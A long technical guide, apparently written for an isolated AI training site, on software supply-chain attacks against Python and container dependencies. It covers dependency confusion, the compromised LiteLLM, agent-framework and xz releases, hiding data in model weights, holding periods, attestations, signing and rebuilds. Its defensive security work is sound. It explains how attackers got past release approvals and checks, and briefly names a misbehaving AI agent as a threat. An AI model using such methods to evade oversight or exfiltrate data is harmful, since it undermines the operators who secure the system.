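Dependency confusion is an attack in which someone publishes a package on a public index under the name of a company's private package. Suppose a company has an internal library called trainkit, version 1.4, and an attacker uploads a malicious trainkit 99.0 to PyPI. If the company has configured pip to search both its private index and PyPI, pip gives neither index priority and normally installs the attacker's package because its version number is higher. In December 2022, an attacker used the same weakness against PyTorch's nightly builds.

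Isolating the environment doesn't remove this risk, because the staging area is still connected to the internet when it resolves packages. If pip chooses the attacker's trainkit there, the lockfile will record that package's digest, and every later digest check will pass. A full mirror can also bring the attacker's package inside and make it available alongside the private one.

pip's option for an extra index is the usual cause. Its name suggests that pip uses the second index only when the first has no suitable package, but pip combines the results. The safest arrangement is to give pip a single internal index and let that server decide where each name comes from. Names of private packages should come only from the private repository, even if PyPI has a higher version. devpi applies a rule like this by default. A company can also register its private names on PyPI, although this makes the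 names public.

Other installers do give some indexes priority over others. uv normally stops at the first index that contains a package, and conda has a strict setting with a similar effect. This blocks the trainkit attack if the private index comes first, but it can leave a project with old software. PyTorch's index includes copies of other projects' packages, such as version 9.3.0 of the image library Pillow and a list of trusted web certificates from 2022. If PyTorch's index comes first, an installer that stops there may never find newer versions. Staff should configure the installer to use that index only for PyTorch and the packages built to go with it.

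Version labels can cause confusion even when there is no attacker. PyTorch's index has offered a build labelled 2.9.1+cu128, where the suffix gives the CUDA version. pip ranks it above plain 2.9.1, but either one satisfies a request for exactly 2.9.1. Two researchers with different index settings can therefore install different builds from the same requirements. Comparing the builds' digests will show the difference.

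### Failures and their signs

When a dependency is missing, installation normally stops with the message "No matching distribution found". The same message appears if the package is present but only for another Python version or processor, so staff should check the files on the server before requesting another transfer. If the missing package is optional, installation succeeds, and an import error appears when the program first uses the feature that needs it, perhaps hours into a job.

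A new package may also be invisible to pip for a few minutes. Since version 26.2, pip has followed the package index's caching settings, and PyPI's are set so that pip reuses a package's listing for ten minutes. An internal server with the same setting will cause the same delay, but pip has an option to refresh a listing early. A longer delay suggests that imports have stopped. To detect this, staff can import a tiny test package each day, with the date as its version number, and set an alarm for when the newest version is more than a day old.

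Publishers sometimes yank a release from PyPI, as Nvidia did with cuDNN 9.25.0.15. Installers then ignore that release unless a user requests that exact version. A mirror that copied the file earlier may not show that it was yanked, and a plain folder of wheels cannot record it. Even if the mirror does record it, installing from a lockfile can still install the yanked release, because lockfiles specify exact versions. Staff outside the isolated environment should compare the internal package list with PyPI every week and report yanked or deleted releases to the teams that use them.

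Renamed packages are easy to spot by their size. Nvidia renamed its CUDA 13 matrix library from nvidia-cublas-cu13 to nvidia-cublas and left a 1.4-kilobyte placeholder under the old name. If the approved list still has the old name, the repository will receive the placeholder instead of the library, which is about 400 megabytes.

A container tag can be moved to a different image, so two machines may run images with the same name but behave differently because they downloaded them on different days. If the tag's digest inside the isolated environment differs from the one in the staging record, someone has moved the tag or replaced the image. Referring to images by digest in job files avoids this problem.

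Licence terms can also restrict a mirror. PyTorch has a permissive BSD-style licence, but PyPI lists an earlier cuBLAS package as proprietary Nvidia software. A licence to use such a library does not always allow passing copies to contractors or other companies. Anaconda requires many larger organisations to pay for its default channels, whereas the community channel conda-forge is free. Lawyers should review the terms before the first bulk copy, and the lockfile review should flag any package whose licence has changed.

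## Malicious code that arrives in trusted packages

An internal repository delivers the packages staff approved, including any that an attacker tampered with before staff received them. On 21 October 2026, an attacker took over the release system of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many AI models, and published a version containing code that stole passwords. The file had the right name, came from the right project and had a digest that matched the one on PyPI, so a site could have followed its import procedure correctly that morning and still approved it.

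### Ways into a trusted package

| Route | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen account | Publishes a new version as the maintainer | PyTorch Lightning (2026) |
| Compromised build system | Adds code while the project builds a release | SolarWinds (2020) |
| Hostile maintainer | Earns the right to publish, then abuses it | xz (2024) |
| Look-alike name | Registers a name that people mistake for another | fabrice (2021–2024) |
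| Poisoned dependency | Puts the malicious code in a package that the target requires | axios (2026) |

An attack can combine several of these. The axios attacker, for example, hijacked a maintainer's account on npm, the main index of JavaScript packages, then made axios require a second package that contained the malware. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a malicious PyPI package from its model Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency.

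### LiteLLM's two compromises in 2026

Attackers compromised Trivy, a scanner that looks for known flaws in software, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the first LiteLLM attack to a token exposed through it. On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM. Someone reported them after 1 hour 19 minutes, and PyPI quarantined them 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. By then, users had downloaded them more than 119,000 times.

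A researcher first raised the alarm after his computer malfunctioned when he loaded the compromised LiteLLM code, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). The code collected cloud keys and other passwords. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* adds that the code tried to start privileged containers on every machine in a Kubernetes cluster and could install a service that checked for more programs to run.

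Inside an isolated environment, the code could not have sent the passwords out or fetched more programs. But the privileged containers needed only the cluster's own network, so the code might still have spread to every training machine.

The staging area would have been more exposed because it has an internet connection. Its staff may well use Trivy, the default scanner in the Harbor container registry. A site should therefore check new versions of its inspection tools as carefully as the packages they inspect.

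*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) explains that the October attack began in May, when LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an experimental system. The team noticed but did not revoke the key. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to obtain a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and then stole tokens from two engineers.

The attacker pointed the official release system at a malicious repository, started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Approval normally required a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that rule earlier in the week so it could publish more often. Wang notes that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

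The malicious version stayed on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* repeats the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. The attacker also replaced the container images tagged "latest" and "main-stable" for over two and a half hours. A site that copied either image by its tag during that time, rather than by an approved digest, would have received the malicious version.

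This version stole passwords and loaded tools that let the attacker run commands remotely. Both functions would have failed without a connection. However, if a staging machine had installed the package for testing, the attacker could have stolen its passwords, including any that gave access to the import system.

### Two attacks on other AI packages

On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. One stayed available for 31 minutes and the other for about 8, with an estimated 150 downloads (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*). The attacker uploaded the second version after PyPI had quarantined the first, so anyone who assumed the newest release was the fix would have installed more malware.

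The credential stealer in Microsoft's Python agent framework also tried to obtain new access tokens from cloud services, so changing stored passwords is not enough to recover from such an attack (Help Net Security, *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework*, 2026). An expert quoted in the article recommends keeping an internal mirror of approved package versions and blocking unapproved outbound connections. An isolated environment already has both protections, but its staging area may lack them.

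PyTorch Lightning is a training framework, so an isolated AI site is more likely to need it inside. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* describes two versions released on 30 April 2026, after attackers took over the publisher's account. The malicious code in them collected developers' credentials and published infected versions of packages.

Such code could not reach PyPI from inside the isolated environment, but similar code could infect an internal package index if it found a password that allows uploads. Only the import process should be able to upload to that index. Researchers can share their own packages through a separate index.

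### The Shai-Hulud worm

Shai-Hulud was a worm, a program that spreads without further action by its author. It spread through npm in September and November 2025, using credentials stolen from a developer to publish infected versions of that developer's packages. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) cites figures from the security company ReversingLabs of more than 1,000 compromised packages and an estimated 25,000 exposed GitHub repositories. Researchers noticed the first wave within about a day.

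Isolation would have prevented the worm from sending out credentials or spreading through public packages. But GitLab researchers found that the second wave's code would destroy a user's files if it lost access to both GitHub and npm. An isolated machine can't reach either, so running the worm there might have triggered the deletion.

### Two attacks that stayed hidden longer

The attack on xz, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, took years to prepare. A contributor using the name Jia Tan gained the maintainer's trust and became a maintainer too. Version 5.6.0, released on 24 February 2024, contained a backdoor that allowed anyone with a particular private key to run commands on an affected computer through its remote-login service. The backdoor reached mainly test versions of Linux distributions. Microsoft engineer Andres Freund revealed it 34 days after the release, having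 investigated logins that took about half a second too long.

Nobody outside an isolated environment could have connected to that login service, but an insider with the private key could have used the backdoor to get past the barriers between users and take over machines they had no permission to enter.

In the SolarWinds attack, which the US government attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service, intruders altered the company's build system. SolarWinds then signed and distributed infected updates to Orion, its network-management software, from March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed them, and the intruders went further into the networks of a much smaller number. The security company FireEye exposed the attack that December.

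The Orion backdoor could wait up to two weeks before contacting its operators. A five-minute sandbox test would have missed it, and its valid signature would have made it look trustworthy. In an isolated environment, the backdoor would have received no commands and probably done nothing. But an attacker who knew the target was isolated could have written code that needed no commands.

### What isolation blocks and what it leaves

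| What the code tries to do | Result inside |
|---|---|
| Send passwords or weights to an outside server | Fails |
| Receive live commands from the attacker | Fails, though later imports could carry instructions |
| Spread to other machines | Can succeed over the internal network |
| Delete files or stop programs | Can succeed |
| Alter weights or training calculations | Can succeed |
| Hide data in a file | Can succeed, and leaks the data if someone exports the file |

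The 2026 attacks described here were mainly meant to steal credentials for use elsewhere. This is good news for isolated sites, but it partly reflects who the attackers were. Criminals want passwords they can use or sell, while a state may want to sabotage a rival's AI project.

Some destructive code has come from legitimate maintainers. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) mentions colors, a JavaScript package whose maintainer published a destructive update in protest. The update put programs into an endless loop, which works equally well without a network connection.

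A malicious training library could do subtler damage. It has access to the model's weights while it runs, so it could change some of them or introduce small errors into the calculations. Digests calculated after the change would not reveal it. None of the attacks above altered a model's weights, so this risk is inferred from what such code could do.

Developers can check a library for malicious code by repeating random training steps on separate machines with an older version or a different library. If malicious code changed 1 per cent of the steps, a sample of 300 would very probably include an altered one. Repeating 300 steps from a run of 300,000 would add only 0.1 per cent to the computation. Normal rounding differences between machines could still hide a very small change.

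A delayed trigger is harder to test for. Setting the sandbox's clock forward by 30 days and then by a year may activate code that waits for a date, but it won't activate code that waits for a certain number of accelerators or a particular model name.

Malicious code can also hide data in a file that an employee later exports. In a model with one billion weights, the last binary digits of all the weights could together hold 125 megabytes of hidden data, enough for 2,500 design notes of 50 kilobytes each. Rounding the weights to fewer digits before export would remove data hidden there. The site should do this on a machine that does not run the training software, or the same malicious code could add the data again.

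### How much a holding period helps

How many attacks a waiting period (also called a holding period or cooldown) stops depends on how long malicious releases normally survive:

| Attack | Time until discovery or removal | Stopped by a 7-day hold? |
|---|---|---|
| agent-framework, November 2026 | 31 minutes and about 8 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
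| telnyx, a communications library, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes |
| axios, March 2026 | A few hours | Yes |
| torchtriton, a fake PyTorch dependency, December 2022 | About 5 days | Yes |
| xz, 2024 | 34 days | No |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About 9 months | No |
| fabrice, 2021–2024 | About 3 years 8 months | No |

A hold of either 7 or 14 days would have stopped the same six of these nine attacks. Software engineer William Woodruff examined ten attacks, including xz, and found that eight had lasted less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026). A 14-day hold would have stopped nine of the ten, missing only xz, according to a passage quoted in *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025).

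These samples are small. Even if Woodruff's ten cases were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of attacks stopped would be 44 to 97 per cent for a 7-day hold and 55 to nearly 100 per cent for a 14-day hold. Both lists also leave out undiscovered attacks, so the real shares are probably lower.

PyPI's response times also support a hold of about a week. In 2025, PyPI handled 66 per cent of malware reports within 4 hours and 92 per cent within 24 hours, and the slowest took 4 days (PyPI, 2025). A 7-day hold therefore leaves 3 days for someone to report a malicious release, even if PyPI then takes 4 days to remove it.

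Obscure packages may go unreported for much longer. The package fabrice, whose name imitated the popular tool fabric, stole cloud credentials from March 2021 to November 2024. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious packages, reports that fabrice was downloaded 37,100 times. A 14-day hold would have made no practical difference, but a reviewer could have stopped it by comparing its name with that of the package the researcher meant to install.

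A hold also works best against attacks that isolation already limits. The fast cases above mostly involved stealing credentials, while long-hidden code is a greater danger inside the isolated environment. A hold therefore mainly protects the connected staging area. It has to end before staff install, build or test the package there, because any of these steps could run the package's code.

Some critics argue that cooldowns work only because other people don't use them. Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that they turn people who install early into unpaid testers. A related objection, from insanitybit, is that past detection times may not hold if everyone waits. These objections are becoming more relevant because GitHub's automatic update tool, Dependabot, now waits at least three days by default, according to a July 2026 notice that Willison quotes.

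Recent cases support both sides. A user discovered the March LiteLLM attack after running the code, but three security companies caught the agent-framework releases. Those companies can examine a new package whether or not users install it. An isolated site can also help by scanning releases during the hold, without running them, and reporting anything suspicious to PyPI.

### What waiting costs

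Suppose a site imports 1,000 releases a year and 20 of them fix security flaws. Holding each release for 7 days before importing it adds 140 days of exposure in total, counting each flaw separately, and a 14-day hold adds 280. If attackers could realistically reach three of those flaws inside the environment, the exposure that matters is 21 or 42 days. An emergency route that takes one day would reduce it to 3 days.

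A flaw has usually existed for years before anyone discloses it. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) puts the median time from the first vulnerable release to disclosure at about 71 months. A further week of exposure after disclosure adds only 0.3 per cent to that time, but it can increase the risk by far more, because many more attackers know about a flaw once it is public.

Seven days is a sensible default delay for ordinary packages. It is also the most common choice among early users of Dependabot's cooldown, making up 64.3 per cent of the general delays that Tanaka and colleagues found. Doubling the delay to fourteen days would have stopped one more attack in Woodruff's list and no additional attacks in the table above. The longer delay may still suit software with high privileges that the site rarely updates.

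The hold should start when the publisher uploads the release, not when a researcher asks for it, so a version that is already a month old needs no extra wait. On the final day of the hold, staff must check again whether PyPI has removed the release or anyone has issued a warning about it, because the wait only helps if they learn of problems found in the meantime.

Sites should consult more than one source for notices of attacks. OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026) appeared in that form on 29 June, so a site that relied on this entry alone would have learned of the attack 60 days after the maintainers' original notice.

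Checks have to continue after approval, since the backdoored xz release would have passed either hold. Packages removed from an index can also remain in its mirrors. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found more than 4,500 malicious packages in major PyPI mirrors. When staff learn of a bad release, they should send its digest into the isolated environment as an urgent recall, block it on the internal index and search for every machine that installed it.

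### An emergency exception

PyPI recommends combining cooldowns with vulnerability scanning so that security fixes do not have to wait. Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, skip the delay for these fixes by default. An isolated site should be more selective, because an attacker could describe a malicious release as an urgent fix:

1. Staff confirm the flaw and the version that fixes it with the maintainers' advisory and a second source.
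2. They decide whether an insider, an imported file or a misbehaving AI agent could reach the flaw inside. If not, the fix waits for seven days like any other release.
3. They look for a temporary remedy, such as turning off the affected feature or blocking one file type.
4. If possible, they add only the few corrected lines to the version already in use. Otherwise, they compare every file in the new release with the old one.
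5. The package skips the waiting period but still goes through signature checks, malware scans and sandbox tests.
6. Two people approve it, including one from outside the team that requested it. Each confirms the approval in person or with a hardware key.
7. Staff install it first on a few machines without access to valuable weights, and keep the old version ready in case they need to return to it.

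Each exception should cover one digest and expire automatically. The sixth step requires more than two ordinary accounts because an attacker can compromise both. In the October LiteLLM attack, the attacker had stolen tokens for both the engineer who started the release and the one who approved it. Relaxing the rules generally during a busy week would create the same weakness.

The fix for the file-name flaw in Hugging Face's datasets library is a realistic candidate for the one-day emergency route. The fix came out four days after the flaw's database entry, so it would reach a site about 5 days after that entry by the emergency route, compared with at least 11 days under a 7-day hold. Until it arrived, staff could import only datasets that they had rebuilt in a simpler format.

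### Signs of a malicious package

Attempts to connect to a public address are one of the clearest signs of malicious code inside the environment, because no program there has a good reason to make them. The site can direct all such attempts to a monitoring server that records the program, address and time but forwards nothing. The server should also record DNS queries, which computers normally use to find a server's address, because torchtriton tried to send stolen data through encrypted DNS queries.

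Some legitimate libraries also contact outside servers to report usage or check for updates. Staff should turn these functions off during setup. Otherwise, they may miss an alert about malicious code among hundreds of harmless ones each day.

Code that runs during installation is another warning sign. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found that 94.4 per cent of malicious packages attacked during installation, and another 4.2 per cent acted when a program loaded them. A wheels-only rule blocks build scripts but not startup files, which Python runs every time it starts, even if no program uses the package. The October LiteLLM release and both agent-framework releases used startup files.

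Few ordinary packages need a startup file, so staff can keep a short list of approved ones and hold any package that adds another. They should inspect the unpacked wheel without installing it, or the file may run before anyone sees it.

Changes between versions can reveal an attack even if the package still works normally. A small bug fix that adds a compiled program, a new dependency or code that reads other programs' passwords needs an explanation. So does code that appears in the release but not in the project's public repository, as happened with LiteLLM in March. The October container's build record named a repository whose name differed from the real one's by a hyphen, and checking the container's attestations might have caught the mismatch.

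Automated detectors can help with this comparison. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested a detector on 1,596 packages used by a large software company over 37 days, and it averaged 1.24 false alarms a day. At the same rate, a repository of 3,000 packages would produce about 2.3 a day, or 23 minutes of work if each takes ten minutes. Detectors will also miss some attacks. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) points out that malicious and harmless packages use the same operating-system functions, so a detector has to infer what the code is for.

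If staff find a malicious package inside the environment, they should disconnect the affected machines before running Python again, because any startup file the package installed would run again. They should preserve a copy of the disks for investigation and rebuild the machines from a trusted image. They should then restart training from a checkpoint saved before the package arrived, and check any files created since its arrival before exporting them.

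## Checking where software came from before admitting it

A program can find a mismatch like the wrong repository name in October's LiteLLM build record without running any of the container's code. This check belongs at the import gate, the set of checks and approvals that a file must pass before it leaves the staging area. The gate should answer four questions about each file:

| Question | What helps to answer it | What can still be wrong |
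|---|---|---|
| Is this the file the publisher released? | Digest and signature | A thief may have used the publisher's account or key |
| Who built it? | Sigstore certificate or PyPI attestation | An attacker may control the build system |
| Which source code did it come from? | SLSA provenance or an independent rebuild | The source code may itself be malicious |
| Does the site's policy allow it? | Bill of materials and a list of approved publishers | The bill of materials may be incomplete |

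### Signatures, attestations and build levels

An ordinary signature relies on a private key that the publisher must keep safe for years. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source projects, replaces that key with one that lasts only minutes. When a project builds a release on GitHub, the build job proves its identity to Sigstore, receives a certificate for a new key, signs the file and discards the key. The certificate lists the repository, the workflow file (the script that controls the build) and the branch or tag. Sigstore also records the signature in Rekor, a public log where the project's owners can look for signatures they did not make. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) says this design significantly reduces the burden of managing keys.

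Most attestations use version 1 of the in-toto format, which has a subject (the file's name and digest) and a predicate (the statement about that file). A common predicate is build provenance in the SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) format. According to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, this provenance includes the repository and commit, details of the workflow, and how it built the file.

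SLSA also grades builds. Its *Build* page requires provenance at level 1, mainly to help find mistakes. At level 2, a hosted build service must sign the provenance, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a hardened service that also resists tampering during the build. The current version, 1.2, dates from November 2025 and adds a separate Source Track for how people write, review and manage code (SLSA (2025)). A supplier that claims "SLSA level 3" should therefore specify the track and version, especially since an early version had a single scale of four levels.

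PEP 740, a Python packaging standard, lets a package index host attestations alongside its files. PyPI (2024) began accepting them in November 2024. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that most projects need no changes if they already use trusted publishing, in which a build job uploads releases under its own identity instead of a stored password.

PyPI checks who signed an attestation. A publish attestation must come from the registered workflow, while SLSA provenance may come from any workflow in the same repository. PyPI suggests that users apply their own policy to SLSA provenance. Python's *PEP 740* makes no recommendation on whether pip should verify attestations, so the gate should verify them with a separate tool.

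A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components inside a package or container. The two main formats are SPDX (version 3.0.1, released in December 2024) and CycloneDX (version 1.7, released in October 2025). If someone discovers another backdoor like the one in xz, staff can search the SBOMs in the isolated environment for the affected version within minutes. But an SBOM does not prove where a component came from, and it can omit code that a developer copied into a compiled file.

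### How common attestations are

Adoption figures vary because researchers count different things. PyPI reports that 17 per cent of uploads in 2025 had an attestation. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, instead checked the latest release of each package in four registries, including PyPI, and found attestations for 2.0 to 6.6 per cent. The share of uploads is probably higher because projects that release often are more likely to have automated their builds.

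Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, sampled packages with regular releases and found that 40 per cent of those on PyPI had an attestation on at least one release. Trail of Bits' *Are we PEP 740 yet?* tracks the 360 most-downloaded PyPI packages, and Sigstore put the share of these with attestations at just over 5 per cent when the feature launched. None of these sources gives a separate figure for machine-learning packages. The share among a site's own packages is probably between these two figures or higher.

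A site can check how many of its own packages have attestations by querying PyPI for the provenance of every wheel in its lockfile. The training stack described earlier has about 85 packages, so this takes about 85 requests. If only 30 have attestations, a rule requiring them would block the other 55, and staff would soon add so many exceptions that the rule would have little effect.

### A policy that staff can keep switched on

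A more practical rule is to hold a release for review if it has weaker evidence than an earlier one. A stolen password often lets an attacker upload a file without going through the project's normal build job, so the release has no attestation. The JavaScript package manager pnpm has such a rule as an option. Santos-Grueiro found that it blocked the latest version of 1.6 per cent of popular packages and 7.6 per cent of recently updated ones.

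Fourteen of the 16 failures among popular packages came from a single file, version 6.3.1 of the semver library. A maintainer had added a security fix to an old version and published it by hand, without provenance, so the rule blocked a legitimate fix. The gate should send such cases to a reviewer, who can approve a single digest without exempting the whole package.

The gate should also record which publisher it expects for each package. If it compares the full signing identity, including the release tag, it will raise an alert for almost every new version. Santos-Grueiro found that checking the full identity raised an alert for 83.7 per cent of PyPI packages with at least two signed releases. Accepting any tag reduced this to 14.0 per cent. A sensible policy is therefore to require the same repository and workflow file but let the tag change.

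### One wheel and one container

Suppose a team wants a wheel called tokentool 2.3 and a container image for training. Staff have already added the wheel's digest to a lockfile and looked up the digest behind the image's tag.

1. In the staging area, a program calculates the wheel's digest and verifies its attestation. The attestation must contain the same digest, and its certificate must list the repository and workflow expected for tokentool.
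2. The program collects the image's signature, provenance and SBOM, and checks that each refers to the image's digest. A valid attestation for another image proves nothing about this one.
3. It writes a decision record with the digest, the evidence, the policy version and the result. SLSA has a suitable format, the Verification Summary Attestation.
4. Two people review the record and sign it with the organisation's keys.
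5. Both files cross the boundary with their decision records and the original evidence.
6. A machine inside recalculates the digests and verifies the signatures. It then copies the wheel to the package index and the image to the container registry.
7. The cluster verifies the image's signatures again each time a job starts, and refuses any image without them.

The organisation's signature is useful even if the publisher also signed the file. Many packages have no upstream signature, and the rest use several signing systems. If the gate signs every file it admits, machines inside can apply one rule to all of them. NuGet, the package registry for Microsoft's .NET software, can similarly add its own signature to the author's. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that most signing schemes identify only the publisher, not the registry that distributed the file.

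On a Kubernetes cluster, an admission controller can carry out the final step by reviewing each request to start a container and rejecting images that lack the gate's signatures. It should also reject every request when it can't complete the signature check, or an attacker could bypass it by crashing it. If it suddenly rejects every job, the likely cause is an expired key or a fault in the controller, because an attack would usually involve only a few images.

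Wheels need a different approach because Python does not check signatures when it loads a library. Staff can install approved wheels while building a container image and then sign the finished image. The training containers should have read-only software folders so that nobody can add packages later.

A researcher with an interactive notebook can still type new code into a signed container. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues therefore prohibits interactive coding environments for Weight Enclaves.

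### Verifying without a connection

Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, point out that a registry's login checks and audit logs do not travel with the files it distributes. Signatures do, which makes them more useful to an isolated site than to someone who downloads directly from PyPI. But verification tools often rely on online services, so the site has to import substitutes:

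| Online source | Substitute inside |
|---|---|
| Rekor, to confirm that it recorded a signature | A copy of the log's signed proof, stored with the signature |
| Sigstore's current public keys (its trust root) | A copy that staff import and update |
| Lists of revoked certificates | A dated copy, imported regularly |
| Package warnings and withdrawals | The site's own signed recall list |

The stored proof shows that Rekor recorded the signature, but it doesn't cover anything that happened later. If a project's owner finds a forged signature in the log a week after the import, machines inside will keep accepting the file. Someone outside has to watch for reports of forged signatures and send in a recall.

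Sigstore's certificates expire about ten minutes after it issues them, so every certificate will have expired by the time the file arrives. The verification tool must check whether the certificate was valid when the build job signed the file. A tool that checks whether the certificate is valid now will reject every file. If old packages verify but new ones fail, the site's copy of the trust root is probably out of date.

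Staff should obtain the first trust root by two independent routes and compare the copies. Checking the publisher's evidence again inside the isolated environment protects against an intruder who has taken over the staging area, so it is worth doing for packages that have attestations. A simpler site could verify only the gate's signatures there.

### Rollback and freeze attacks

In a rollback attack, someone who controls a package server offers an old, still validly signed release with a known flaw. In a freeze attack, they keep offering the same package list after newer lists exist, so clients never learn about a security fix. Kalu and Davis warn that mirrors and caches can serve old packages in this way.

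The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for preventing these attacks using four signed files. The root file lists the trusted keys, and the targets file lists the approved packages and their digests. The snapshot file lists the current versions of the package lists. The timestamp file identifies the current snapshot and expires soon after it is signed.

Suppose a training machine last saw version 57 of the site's package list. If an attacker offers version 52, the machine refuses it because the number is lower. If the attacker keeps offering version 57 after staff have released version 60, the machine can't detect the freeze from the number and does so only when the timestamp expires. To withdraw a faulty update, staff should publish version 61 with the older package in it, because machines would reject a return to version 59.

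Upstream files can expire during a slow transfer. If a timestamp lasts one day and inspection takes three, the timestamp will expire before the package enters. Staff should check in the staging area that the upstream files are current, then issue the site's own TUF files for use inside.

With weekly deliveries on disk, a ten-day expiry leaves three days for delays, but a freeze could go unnoticed for up to ten days. A site with a data diode could send a new timestamp every day, each valid for two days. Staff should not turn off expiry checks to accept a late delivery, because that would also remove the protection against freezing.

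### Custody of the gate's signing key

An intruder who can use the gate's signing key can make any file look approved. A hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing its key, prevents the intruder from copying the key, but an intruder who controls the attached computer can still use the module to sign a malicious file.

It is safer to give each of five approvers a hardware key and require signatures from any two. One stolen key is then not enough to approve a file, and the site can keep working if three keys are lost. Machines inside should enforce the two-signature rule, since an intruder could change a rule enforced only by the staging area's software. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend technical enforcement when an action needs two people. NIST, whose text they reproduce, suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

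The two approvers should calculate the digest on separate computers. If they use the same one, malicious software on it could display the digest of the approved file while sending a different digest to both keys for signing.

The list of approvers needs protection too, because anyone who can change it can add their own key. A separate set of root keys should sign the list. Staff can keep the root keys in different safes and use them only when an approver joins, leaves or loses a key. The site should test replacing a key before an emergency, because machines inside cannot download the new list.

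Numbering decision records consecutively can expose misuse of the keys used to sign them. If the approvers' log ends at 412 but a file inside the isolated environment has decision number 413, someone has signed that decision outside the procedure. If the keys were stolen, staff would have to replace them and recheck everything admitted since the last date on which they know the keys were safe. At 1,000 releases a year, they would have to recheck about 83 releases for each month since that date.

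### How the checks perform against known attacks

A digest check would have passed in every case below, because each malicious file matched its published digest. The other checks have mixed results:

| Attack | Signature or attestation check | Comparison with source code |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Missed: the company signed the updates | Could have caught it, but customers lacked the source |
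| fabrice, 2021–2024 | Missed: the attacker was the real publisher | Missed: the attacker also controlled the source |
| torchtriton, 2022 | Caught only if policy fixed the expected publisher | Caught if staff used the real project's source |
| xz, 2024 | Missed: a maintainer made the release | Partly caught: the release had a build script missing from the repository |
| Ultralytics, December 2024, first two versions | Missed: the project's own workflow published them | Probably caught |
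| Ultralytics, December 2024, next two versions | Caught: the attestations were missing | Probably caught |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Missed: earlier releases had no attestations | Caught: the repository lacked the malicious code |
| axios, March 2026 | Caught: the evidence was weaker than before | Probably caught: the release had an extra dependency |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Caught only by an exact match on the repository | Caught if staff used the real repository |

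The attestation results for Ultralytics, axios and the March LiteLLM attack come from Santos-Grueiro, who applied pnpm's rule to reconstructed records. The other results are inferences from how each attack worked. The first two malicious versions of Ultralytics' computer-vision software came through the project's normal build process and would have looked legitimate, which shows the main weakness of attestations. Someone with a stolen upload token published the next two, which lacked the usual evidence.

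Across 12 incidents involving stolen credentials, pnpm's rule flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases. The attackers could have avoided detection for 15 of those 17 by adding evidence. For 13 of the 15, provenance from any repository the attackers controlled would have been enough, so a gate that requires provenance from the expected repository would be harder to bypass. But attackers can also take over the real build process. Santos-Grueiro found 119 malicious npm versions published through the projects' own trusted publishers.

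A seven-day hold would have kept out 40 of the same 41 releases, many more than the attestation rule, so there is a strong case for introducing the hold first. Attestation checks are most useful against malicious releases that are not caught during the hold. A patient attacker could still defeat both measures.

### Signing models and datasets

A model often consists of dozens of large files, and an attacker could replace just one of them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. The software signs a manifest that lists every file's digest. Besides Sigstore, it works with ordinary keys and certificates, so an isolated site can use its own. Nvidia uses OpenSSF's format to sign models in its NGC catalogue.

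Verification takes little time compared with loading a large model. At 1 gigabyte per second per processor core, calculating digests for 400 gigabytes of weights takes about seven minutes on one core, or 25 seconds on 16 if the storage can supply data that fast. The check should reject extra files as well as altered ones, because a loading program might run a script that someone added to the folder.

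The same method works for datasets. If more publishers signed their manifests, a site could confirm that nobody had altered a dataset between the publisher and the staging area.

### Rebuilding from source

A site can rely less on the publisher's build system by building a package itself and comparing the result with the published file. This comparison is useful when the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source and tools always produce the same bytes. If a clean build from the real source then differs from the release, an attacker may have altered the official build.

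In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich, White and their colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 10,449 popular PyPI releases with two automated tools. They left out releases with compiled code because neither tool could build them.

| Result | macaron | oss-rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Releases rebuilt | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| Rebuilt wheels with exactly the same bytes | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| Equivalent wheels, among rebuilds from matching source | 60.2% | 78.9% |

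The last row ignores harmless differences, such as the version of the packaging tool. By this looser standard, oss-rebuild reproduced about 42 per cent of all releases in the test. Solarin and colleagues' own tool reproduced about 32 per cent of PyPI packages without attestations. It completed 49.1 per cent of the builds, and 64.6 per cent of those matched.

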